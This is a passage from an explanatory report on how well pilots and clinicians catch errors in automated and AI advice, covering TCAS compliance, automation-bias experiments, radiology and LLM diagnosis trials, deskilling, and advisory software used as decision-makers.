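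The team then describes what would happen if nothing prevented or corrected the error, and rates the severity on the scale used for equipment failures. Next, it looks for safeguards, which can block the error (the aircraft might keep the landing gear from retracting on the ground), make it less likely, help the crew notice and undo it, or help them manage the consequences. Finally, the team rates the severity again with the safeguards in place.

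Suppose a pilot enters the wrong heading after take-off. Without safeguards, the error could end in a collision and be rated catastrophic. If a second pilot or a warning system would reveal the error in time, the assessment team might lower the rating to major. Comparing the two ratings shows how much the result depends on the safeguards, but an ordinary hazard assessment may record only the final one. GAMA recommends paying special attention when safeguards turn an unacceptable result into an acceptable one.

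The method doesn't provide a miss rate. Like ordinary certification, it allows a lower severity rating when an alert helps pilots notice and correct a mistake.

The method is least definite about situations like the MAX accidents. GAMA recommends accepting errors in normal flight if their severity is major or lower, but it recommends no limit for errors that pilots make while responding to a failure, because the failure already has a severity. It also suggests that analysts consider one crew error at a time. A faulty sensor that produces several alerts may lead to several related errors, so manufacturers would still need to test the whole situation in a simulator.

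### Pilots who don't follow correct advice

Collision avoidance shows how pilots respond to a system that is usually right. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed if there is a risk of collision. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

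The designers assumed that a pilot would start to respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at about 1,500 feet a minute. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, compared that assumption with radar recordings from the Boston area. They found that:

- 13% of pilots' responses met the assumption;
- 63% were in the right direction but slower or weaker than assumed;
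- 24% were in the opposite direction.

If the pilots of two aircraft each had a 24% chance of moving the wrong way, and their responses were independent, at least one would do so in

1 − 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.42, or 42% of encounters.

The real danger was much smaller, because many of these aircraft would have missed each other anyway, and Kuchar and Drumm thought some pilots had seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to follow the instruction. But a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path, and manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the instruction defeats the coordination between the two aircraft's systems.

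The figures also predate a redesign. One spoken instruction, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", didn't specify a direction, and some pilots climbed or descended faster when they should have levelled off. A later version, compulsory on airliners in Europe since December 2015, replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". The Boston percentages therefore shouldn't be used as estimates of compliance today, but they show how far pilots' behaviour was from the design assumption after the system had been in use for well over a decade.

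When a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, the Boeing crew was following its collision avoidance system, TCAS, and the Tupolev crew was following air traffic control. The aircraft had been approaching each other at the same altitude at night. Germany's accident investigators reported that a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

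The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the crew kept following the controller's instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advisory, which was also to descend. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

Several other safeguards had failed that night. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone line and the visual conflict warning on his radar display. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call, but couldn't get through. The controller also couldn't see the instructions that TCAS was giving the pilots.

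The investigators criticised the people involved and also the international and company instructions on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to air traffic control. In a near-collision over Japan 17 months earlier, a crew had likewise followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

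This rule makes sense because a pilot has only seconds to respond and the two aircraft must coordinate their manoeuvres. But while a pilot trained to obey immediately makes correct advice more effective, that pilot is unlikely to catch wrong advice. Assessors therefore can't give the same pilot full credit for both prompt obedience and careful checking, even if the display is officially only advisory.

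### Pilots who follow wrong advice

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested the opposite mistake in *Automation Bias*. Twenty-five airline pilots flew a simulator whose modern cockpit automation failed at certain points. For example, it didn't correctly carry out a change of altitude or heading, although the instruments showed the discrepancy. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures.

The researchers also gave the pilots a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who faced this event shut the engine down. In interviews afterwards, pilots said that such a message alone would not be enough to show there was a fire. About two-thirds remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Asking pilots is therefore a poor way to find out whether they will check an alert.

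In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how much an automated aid changes the rate at which people miss events. They asked 80 students to watch gauges and respond to events in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. All the students knew that the gauges were completely reliable, and those with an aid also knew that it could make mistakes.

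The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, nearly 14 times the 3% missed by students who watched the gauges without it. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and the students who had the aid followed it about 65% of the time.

A safety assessment that used the unaided students' 3% would have greatly overestimated how well the human check worked. The effects may differ in size on airliners, since the participants were students and nobody's life was at stake. But the aid was wrong in 12 of 100 events, which gave the students many more chances to learn to distrust it than pilots have with certified equipment. The experienced pilots in the earlier study also missed many failures, so inexperience alone probably doesn't explain the students' results.

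Adding a second pilot doesn't necessarily reduce errors from automation bias. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many of these errors as pilots flying alone. Two pilots who read the same display can trust it for the same reason. Holding people accountable for their results seems more promising. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

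Pilots also correct many failures that never become accidents. An FAA and industry working group reported in 2013 that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five. Most of these malfunctions are minor or easy to see, so the crews' success with them is little evidence of how they would handle a hidden software error. It does show that removing pilots would remove a safeguard that operates every day, and accident statistics don't count the accidents it prevents.

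### From analysing to choosing

A human check may weaken when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, which combines 18 experiments from several fields. They ranked the automation in each experiment by how much of the work it did, using the four stages described earlier. They then compared how well people performed when the automation worked and when it failed.

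More automation improved routine performance and usually reduced workload, but it also made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and selected an action. People who receive a recommendation can skip working out for themselves what to do, which is when they might otherwise notice that something doesn't fit.

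This boundary is close to the one between software that informs a medical decision and software that drives one. It supports giving a human check more credit when the person receives information than when they receive a recommended action. The two boundaries don't match exactly, because the stroke software in the top medical tier only analyses information. The medical tiers also reflect how much harm a wrong output could do, which these experiments didn't measure.

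Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two kinds of advice in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. In a simulator, 27 pilots had to respond to ice buildup, which requires different actions on the wings than on the tail. Some pilots had a display that showed where the ice was, some had one that told them what to do, and some had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those without a display, especially if the display gave commands. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that displays of the situation may be preferable to commands in risky work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

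This is some of the clearest evidence for treating information and recommendations differently, because the pilots had the same task and only the form of the help changed. It also shows that wrong information about where the ice is can lead pilots to the wrong response, even when the display doesn't recommend a response.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute how widely the pattern applies. They reported in 2020 that they didn't find the expected trade-off when licensed operators worked in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Many of the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined used simplified tasks, while professionals in a real control room have colleagues, procedures and other sources of information. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason to test a recommendation system more thoroughly than a display of facts, but it doesn't provide a miss rate for either.

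Designers of AI assistants can use the same distinction to keep pilots thinking. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots try computer support for choosing a diversion airport. One version recommended airports, while another continuously pointed out relevant facts, such as changes in the weather, so that pilots could form their own plan. The continuous support helped pilots consider factors that the system did not. Adding recommendations to it sped up their decisions but could interrupt their reasoning.

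People can also be too sceptical of an assistant. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Strategic Conformance*, had 16 air traffic controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. The controllers later saw some of their own solutions again, disguised as advice from a computer, and rejected about a quarter of them. A controller who often overrules the software may therefore look like an effective check while rejecting good advice. To measure the check, an experimenter has to plant wrong recommendations among the correct ones and count separately how many of each people reject.

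## How often do clinicians catch a wrong AI result?

Medical researchers have run the kind of test a safety assessment needs. They deliberately gave radiologists and hospital doctors wrong AI output and counted how often the clinicians still reached the right answer. In most of these experiments, clinicians failed to correct between a third and four-fifths of the errors, compared with the one in ten assumed in the earlier skin-clinic example.

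Clinicians get some cases wrong even without AI, so a high miss rate doesn't prove that the AI misled anyone. To tell whether wrong advice is worse than no advice, researchers also need to know how clinicians perform alone, and some well-known experiments lack that comparison.

How often clinicians catch an error also depends on its type. A clinician can look at the spot marked by a false alarm and reject the alarm, but a missed finding leaves no mark, so the clinician has to search the whole image as they would without the AI.

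### Missed cancers and wrong alarms

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested both types of error on ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas and scores each one. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 normal mammograms that it marked as suspicious.

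Working alone, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39% when using the AI. The miss rate on these cancers more than doubled, from 29% to 61%, so the wrong output was much worse than none. Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on points in these images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop is small compared with the rise in missed cancers, so readers may also have seen some tumours and judged them harmless because the software hadn't marked them.

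False alarms had the opposite effect. Without AI, readers correctly cleared only 21% of the normal mammograms that the software had marked, and with AI they cleared 39%. The low first figure shows that these images were hard for people as well as for the software. Readers may have been reassured when the tool gave its marks low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool displayed three marks, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI.

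The researchers advise vendors to concentrate on reducing missed findings, since readers can dismiss false marks. But a tool set to miss fewer findings usually adds more marks, and readers took a median of 34 seconds over images with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over images with none.

False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14 with AI. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 19.

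### Faulty advice from a language model

Language models write out a diagnosis with reasons, rather than marking a spot as a mammography tool does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

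Physicians with error-free advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the group with flawed advice. The second figure covers all six cases, including the three with good advice. If that group did as well on its three good cases as the other group did, its accuracy *x* on the flawed cases follows from

(90.5 + *x*) ÷ 2 = 76.1, so *x* = 61.7%.

The physicians would then have been wrong on about 38% of the flawed cases, or about 46% using the researchers' statistically adjusted difference. Some of those mistakes were unrelated to the AI, since physicians with good advice were wrong almost 10% of the time. But only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the miss rate among those who read the bad advice was probably higher.

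The trial shows that doctors follow bad advice even when using it is optional and they have more than 12 minutes per case. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show that flawed advice was worse than none.

Doctors may also sense that an answer is wrong without managing to correct it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, saw a language model's answer and then tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than their first, and sometimes worse. Yet they tended to rate such answers neutrally or negatively. In terms of the three steps of a human check, these doctors may have noticed a problem but not known what to decide instead.

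### The experiments of 2023

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that determines what happens to the patient next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

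| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 55% |

These figures don't show how much the AI reduced radiologists' accuracy, although people often cite them as if they did. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. Even with correct suggestions, they were wrong about a fifth of the time, and the images with wrong suggestions might have been harder. Still, accuracy dropped so much when the suggestions were wrong that the wrong advice very probably did some harm.

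In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. They gave written cases of patients with severe breathing problems to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

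Clinicians' error rate therefore rose from 27% to 38%, a much smaller effect than Dratsch and colleagues seemed to find. Later studies have filled some of the gaps. Taib and colleagues compared a real product with unaided reading. They confirmed that missed findings can do serious harm and showed that false alarms don't always. The trial in Pakistan found the same problem with language models, among doctors trained to use them.

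### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than an AI's own errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which readers diagnosed lung tissue samples both with and without an AI model. In 5,264 readings with AI, the model was wrong 120 times (2.3%). The reader's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of those 120 readings, so the miss rate was at least 78%.

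In 81 of the 93 readings, the diagnosis without AI had also been wrong. In the other 12, the AI turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one. Most of the errors therefore occurred because the same sample was difficult for both the reader and the model, which is the common cause that the earlier formula for joint failures describes. The human check would have been weak even without automation bias.

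The 12 reversals are still a substantial share of the cases where a check could have worked. Without AI, readers were right about at most 39 of these 120 readings (120 − 81), so the wrong advice led readers to reverse at least 31% of their correct diagnoses (12 ÷ 39).

The number of errors caught matters more to a regulator than why they were caught or missed. If the readers caught at most 27 of the 120 errors, their check reduced uncaught errors by at most 23%, whereas the skin-clinic example assumed a 90% reduction.

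| Task and clinicians | Type of AI error | Miss rate without AI | Miss rate with wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, NHS readers | Missed cancer | 29% | 61% |
| Mammograms, NHS readers | Wrong alarm | 79% | 61% |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | Wrong alarm | 37% | 77% |
| Brain scans, very experienced | Wrong alarm | 37% | 37% |
| Causes of breathing problems | Biased model | 27% | 38% |
| Lung tissue | Unplanted errors | At least 68% | At least 78% |
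| Written cases, trained physicians | Wrong diagnosis | Not tested | About 38–46% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the researchers chose cases of different difficulty and scored them differently. For the brain scans, the table counts any rating above "unremarkable" as a miss. But within each row, the difference between the two rates shows the effect of wrong advice. That effect ranges from a large increase to no increase, and in one row the rate falls.

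### Experience, training and time

Experience usually helps. The very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones, and false aneurysm alarms had no effect on the most experienced readers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, people with more experience or more confidence in their own abilities also relied less on the AI. But the readers in Taib and colleagues' study, who were also very experienced, still missed most of the cancers that the AI missed. Expertise may help more when the AI marks something wrongly, because people can judge the mark, than when it misses something.

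A manufacturer therefore can't support its claim with a miss rate for senior specialists if junior doctors will read most of the results. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than experienced ones to follow AI suggestions that overstated the danger. Following such suggestions would send more healthy patients for further tests.

The evidence on training is weaker. Physicians in the Pakistan trial still made many errors after twenty hours of instruction. But Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinicians' reasoning with AI, that every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

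In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make people abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the consequences worse when they relied on the AI. This gives some support to the FDA's concern about urgent decisions. But having plenty of time doesn't necessarily make doctors safe, since the physicians in Pakistan were not in a particular hurry.

People may treat wrong advice from a machine much like wrong advice from a colleague. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate under either label. Telling doctors to be more suspicious of computers may therefore miss part of the problem, which is how people take advice when they are unsure.

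### Which safeguards help?

The best result so far comes from showing doctors how far to trust each answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

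The lights were based on the average rating of three language models from different developers. These models could detect errors that the researchers had planted in ChatGPT's advice. They might do much worse on errors that language models make by themselves, because several models can make the same error, and the light would then be green. The trial also tested the two kinds of information together, so it isn't clear which helped.

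A more drastic measure is to have the AI withhold its prediction when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong predictions but led clinicians to miss more conditions. A withheld prediction can't alert clinicians to a disease they have overlooked, so the measure could do more harm than good in a screening programme.

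Explanations have done little to help clinicians catch AI errors. Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their clinicians heat maps highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray behind the AI's prediction. With a biased model, some of these areas were plainly irrelevant, such as those showing low bone density when the AI was assessing pneumonia. This model lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points among clinicians who saw the heat maps and by 11.3 points among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the study of rare blood diseases, physicians did no better when they also saw the model's step-by-step reasoning.

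The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for an AI that was mostly helpful. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with an added map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map, so the prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained.

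One reason is that many explanations are approximations that a separate method calculates after the prediction. Sánchez points out that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output, and that a persuasive explanation may raise a doctor's trust without helping them judge whether the output is correct. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians also have to understand what an explanation means. These experiments didn't test the plain-language summaries and patient facts that the FDA recommends for exempt decision support, but they give little reason to assume that doctors will reject a wrong recommendation if they can see its basis.

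Asking clinicians to form their own view before they see the AI's seems sensible, because they then have something to compare it with. *Stuck on Suggestions*, in which experts made an independent assessment first, reports an automation-bias rate of 7%, counting cases in which they gave up a correct assessment after wrong advice. This is far lower than the miss rates of Dratsch and colleagues, but it leaves out every case in which the expert was wrong from the start. None of the experiments described here assigned some clinicians to judge first and others to see the AI first, so they can't show how much the order matters. Clinicians in a busy clinic might also treat the first judgement as a formality.

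Accountability is similarly unproven in medicine. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions. Feeling accountable reduced errors among the students in the flight simulation described earlier, but they didn't already have a doctor's legal and professional responsibility.

### Loss of skill after routine use

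Even if a manufacturer measures the miss rate carefully before launch, the rate may rise later because doctors who always work with AI get less practice without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the video to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

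The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

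The doctors' miss rate can't be calculated from their detection rate alone, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma. If, hypothetically, 40% did, the miss rate rose from 29% to 44%. Doctors would need the same searching skill to find a growth that the AI failed to mark.

Critics have other explanations for the decline. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, reports that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the AI was introduced, so they may have paid less attention to each one. Sánchez adds that the patients may have differed between the two periods, and that the study can't show whether any loss of skill lasts. The fairest test would have randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for three months, but the study didn't do this. The result is a reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it isn't a reliable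 estimate of how much skill they lose.

AI could also teach doctors to recognise growths they used to overlook. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial of both effects in doctors with different levels of experience.

If regulators credit doctors with catching the AI's errors, it matters when doctors lose a skill that the AI can replace, because that skill is part of the safety case. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine quoted by Rosenbluth, points out that new technology has made many old skills obsolete without doing harm. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replies that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision. Its performance can change as patients and equipment change. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo,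 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

### Clinicians with AI often do better than clinicians alone

Even when clinicians are poor at catching an AI's errors, the AI may prevent many more errors than it causes. In the lung pathology trial, readers corrected a wrong diagnosis 477 times with the AI, and their accuracy got worse only 32 times. RSNA (2025) likewise reports that AI made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer. That study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used eye tracking, as Taib and colleagues did, but didn't focus on the AI's failures.

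The strongest evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes an analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 20%, cut the share of adenomas they missed by 55%, and lengthened the examination by only nine seconds on average. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* that trainees and less experienced doctors benefit too. Doctors with AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Some of these removals probably followed false alarms that the doctors did not catch. In screening, finding more adenomas may justify the extra removals.

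Language models have shown less benefit in open-ended diagnosis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 is also now an old model. Sánchez suggests that checking a marked spot on an image takes little effort, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This explanation is plausible, but no trial has tested it.

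The results of Jabbour and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often an AI can go badly wrong before it does more harm than good. The ordinary model added 2.9 points of accuracy and the biased one took away 11.3. If a share *q* of patients received the biased predictions, the gains and losses would balance when

2.9 × (1 − *q*) = 11.3 × *q*, so *q* = 0.20.

On these figures, the AI would help on average if it behaved like the biased model for fewer than one patient in five. Those patients would still be worse off with the AI than without it, and if they were all over 80, the serious risk to that group would not show in the average.

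The experiments contain far more errors than most clinicians would see in practice. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, for 47% in the study by Taib and colleagues and for half of the cases in Pakistan. In the lung pathology trial, where nobody planted errors, the figure was 2.3%. Clinicians who see an error in every second or third case can become suspicious, so they may catch a smaller share of errors in practice, where errors are rare. But they may be more careful with a real patient, whom they can examine again and discuss with colleagues. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

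Some products in use are wrong as often as the experiments assume. Sánchez cites an independent study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted to warn of sepsis. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can dismiss a false one but can't count the sepsis patients the model missed.

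## Does software labelled as advice stay advice in use?

A lower hazard rating for advisory software depends on how its manufacturer says people will use it. The manufacturer's description, like most experiments on miss rates, assumes that the clinician sees the output, has the other relevant facts and makes the decision. Hospitals and pilots may use the product differently, but its rating usually stays the same when they do.

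Some stroke software looks for a clot blocking one of the brain's large arteries and alerts the stroke team if it finds a possible one. The FDA has cleared this software only for triage. It can move a scan up the queue, but an imaging physician still has to read every scan, including those the software didn't flag. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to healthcare providers, the FDA warned that some providers might not know this. It cited information from real-world use but gave no figures. The agency wrote that doctors who relied on the software for a diagnosis could miss strokes, and that patients could be injured or die.

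The change of use makes the same error more dangerous. Suppose the software misses a clot. If the team uses it only for triage, the team still reads the scan in its normal turn, and the patient loses only the minutes an alert would have saved. If the team takes the lack of an alert to mean no clot, the patient may not get treatment at all. Some of these programs don't cover every artery in the brain, so the clot may be in one the software doesn't check.

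### How advice becomes a decision

In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggests that over-reliance on stroke software may come from teams trying to do the right thing under tight time constraints. Staffing can make this worse. Suppose a hospital gives its radiologists six hours to read 60 scans, or six minutes each. It then buys software to save time and cuts the reading time to four hours, or four minutes a scan. If a full independent reading takes five minutes, the radiologists can no longer do one for every patient, even though nobody decided to drop the check.

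Saving time is harmless if the software does it by taking over another task, such as typing the report. But if staff spend less time on the reading itself, the hospital is reducing the human check that justified the software's low rating.

A single recommendation is also easier to accept than to reject. A doctor may only have to click once to accept it, but rejecting it means thinking of an alternative, ordering it and perhaps explaining why.

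Hospital rules can require staff to act on an alert. Writing in The Wall Street Journal in 2023, Lisa Bannon described a case at UC Davis Medical Center in California in which an alert indicated that a cancer patient might have sepsis. The patient's nurse, Melissa Beebe, thought the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood counts. But the hospital required nurses to follow a protocol after such an alert. Beebe could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood for testing.

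The hospital had a reason for its rule, since sepsis can kill within hours and nurses who are free to dismiss alerts will sometimes dismiss a real one. Still, an experienced nurse couldn't act on her own judgement when she noticed what she believed was an error. If the manufacturer had described the alert as information for a nurse to weigh, that description wouldn't have matched how the hospital used it.

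### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Staff can also depart from the intended use by ignoring the software. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) cites earlier research that found clinicians override between roughly half and 96% of medication safety alerts. That range is weak evidence of how well they check the alerts, because they may be right to override many of them.

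The newest large study of a sepsis tool, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using this version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first one, described earlier.

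The second version was better at all four sites. For comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of the patients who developed sepsis. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

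At those rates, a doctor who dismissed every alert would be right at least 95% of the time and would catch no sepsis. Two doctors could each receive 100 alerts, five of them real, and one could act only on the five real alerts while the other acted only on five false ones. Both would override 95% of their alerts, so a hospital that tracks only overrides couldn't tell which doctor's checks were useful.

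Patients without an alert are a separate problem. The model can't produce reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and at the University of Michigan this left about 30% of sepsis patients with no usable score before their sepsis began. Of the remaining 70%, the model flagged 60% at the study's threshold:

0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, or 42% of all sepsis patients.

A nurse there who took silence as reassurance would be wrong about more than half of the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

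Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Other hospitals have had encouraging results when they planned who would respond to alerts. In a 2022 randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues showed a sepsis warning to emergency doctors and pharmacists for some patients but not others. Patients in the warning group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group.

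Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a different tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, at five hospitals. Doctors or other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. This tool seems to have remained advice, since clinicians looked at most alerts and rejected many. Patients whose alerts they confirmed within three hours got antibiotics sooner, although those patients may have been easier to recognise as septic.

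Such measurements are rare. The title of one 2026 article sums up the wider evidence: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

The clearest figures on approval without review come from health insurance. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using a program that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. The program was also much simpler than a diagnostic AI. But a doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's signature on a rejection doesn't show that the doctor reviewed the case.

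### Weather images in the cockpit

Small aircraft often have no weather radar. Instead, a cockpit display can show the pilot a "mosaic", a picture that a service provider assembles from many radar stations on the ground and transmits to the aircraft. The display shows the age of the mosaic, but the radar data in it are always older because gathering them and building the picture takes time.

The FAA's *Safety and Interoperability Requirements for Initial Domestic Flight Information Service-Broadcast* (2005) rated misleading information on a display of broadcast flight information as only a minor failure condition, reasoning that pilots should not take evasive action based solely on the display and could get information by radio. *Installation Guidance for Domestic Flight Information Services* (2013), which the FAA has since replaced, was even more direct. It said the information was meant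 to enhance pilots' awareness and the hazard should "therefore" be no worse than minor.

In 2005, the FAA anticipated that pilots might one day use the images in real time to get through severe weather, and wrote that this would change the safety assessment.

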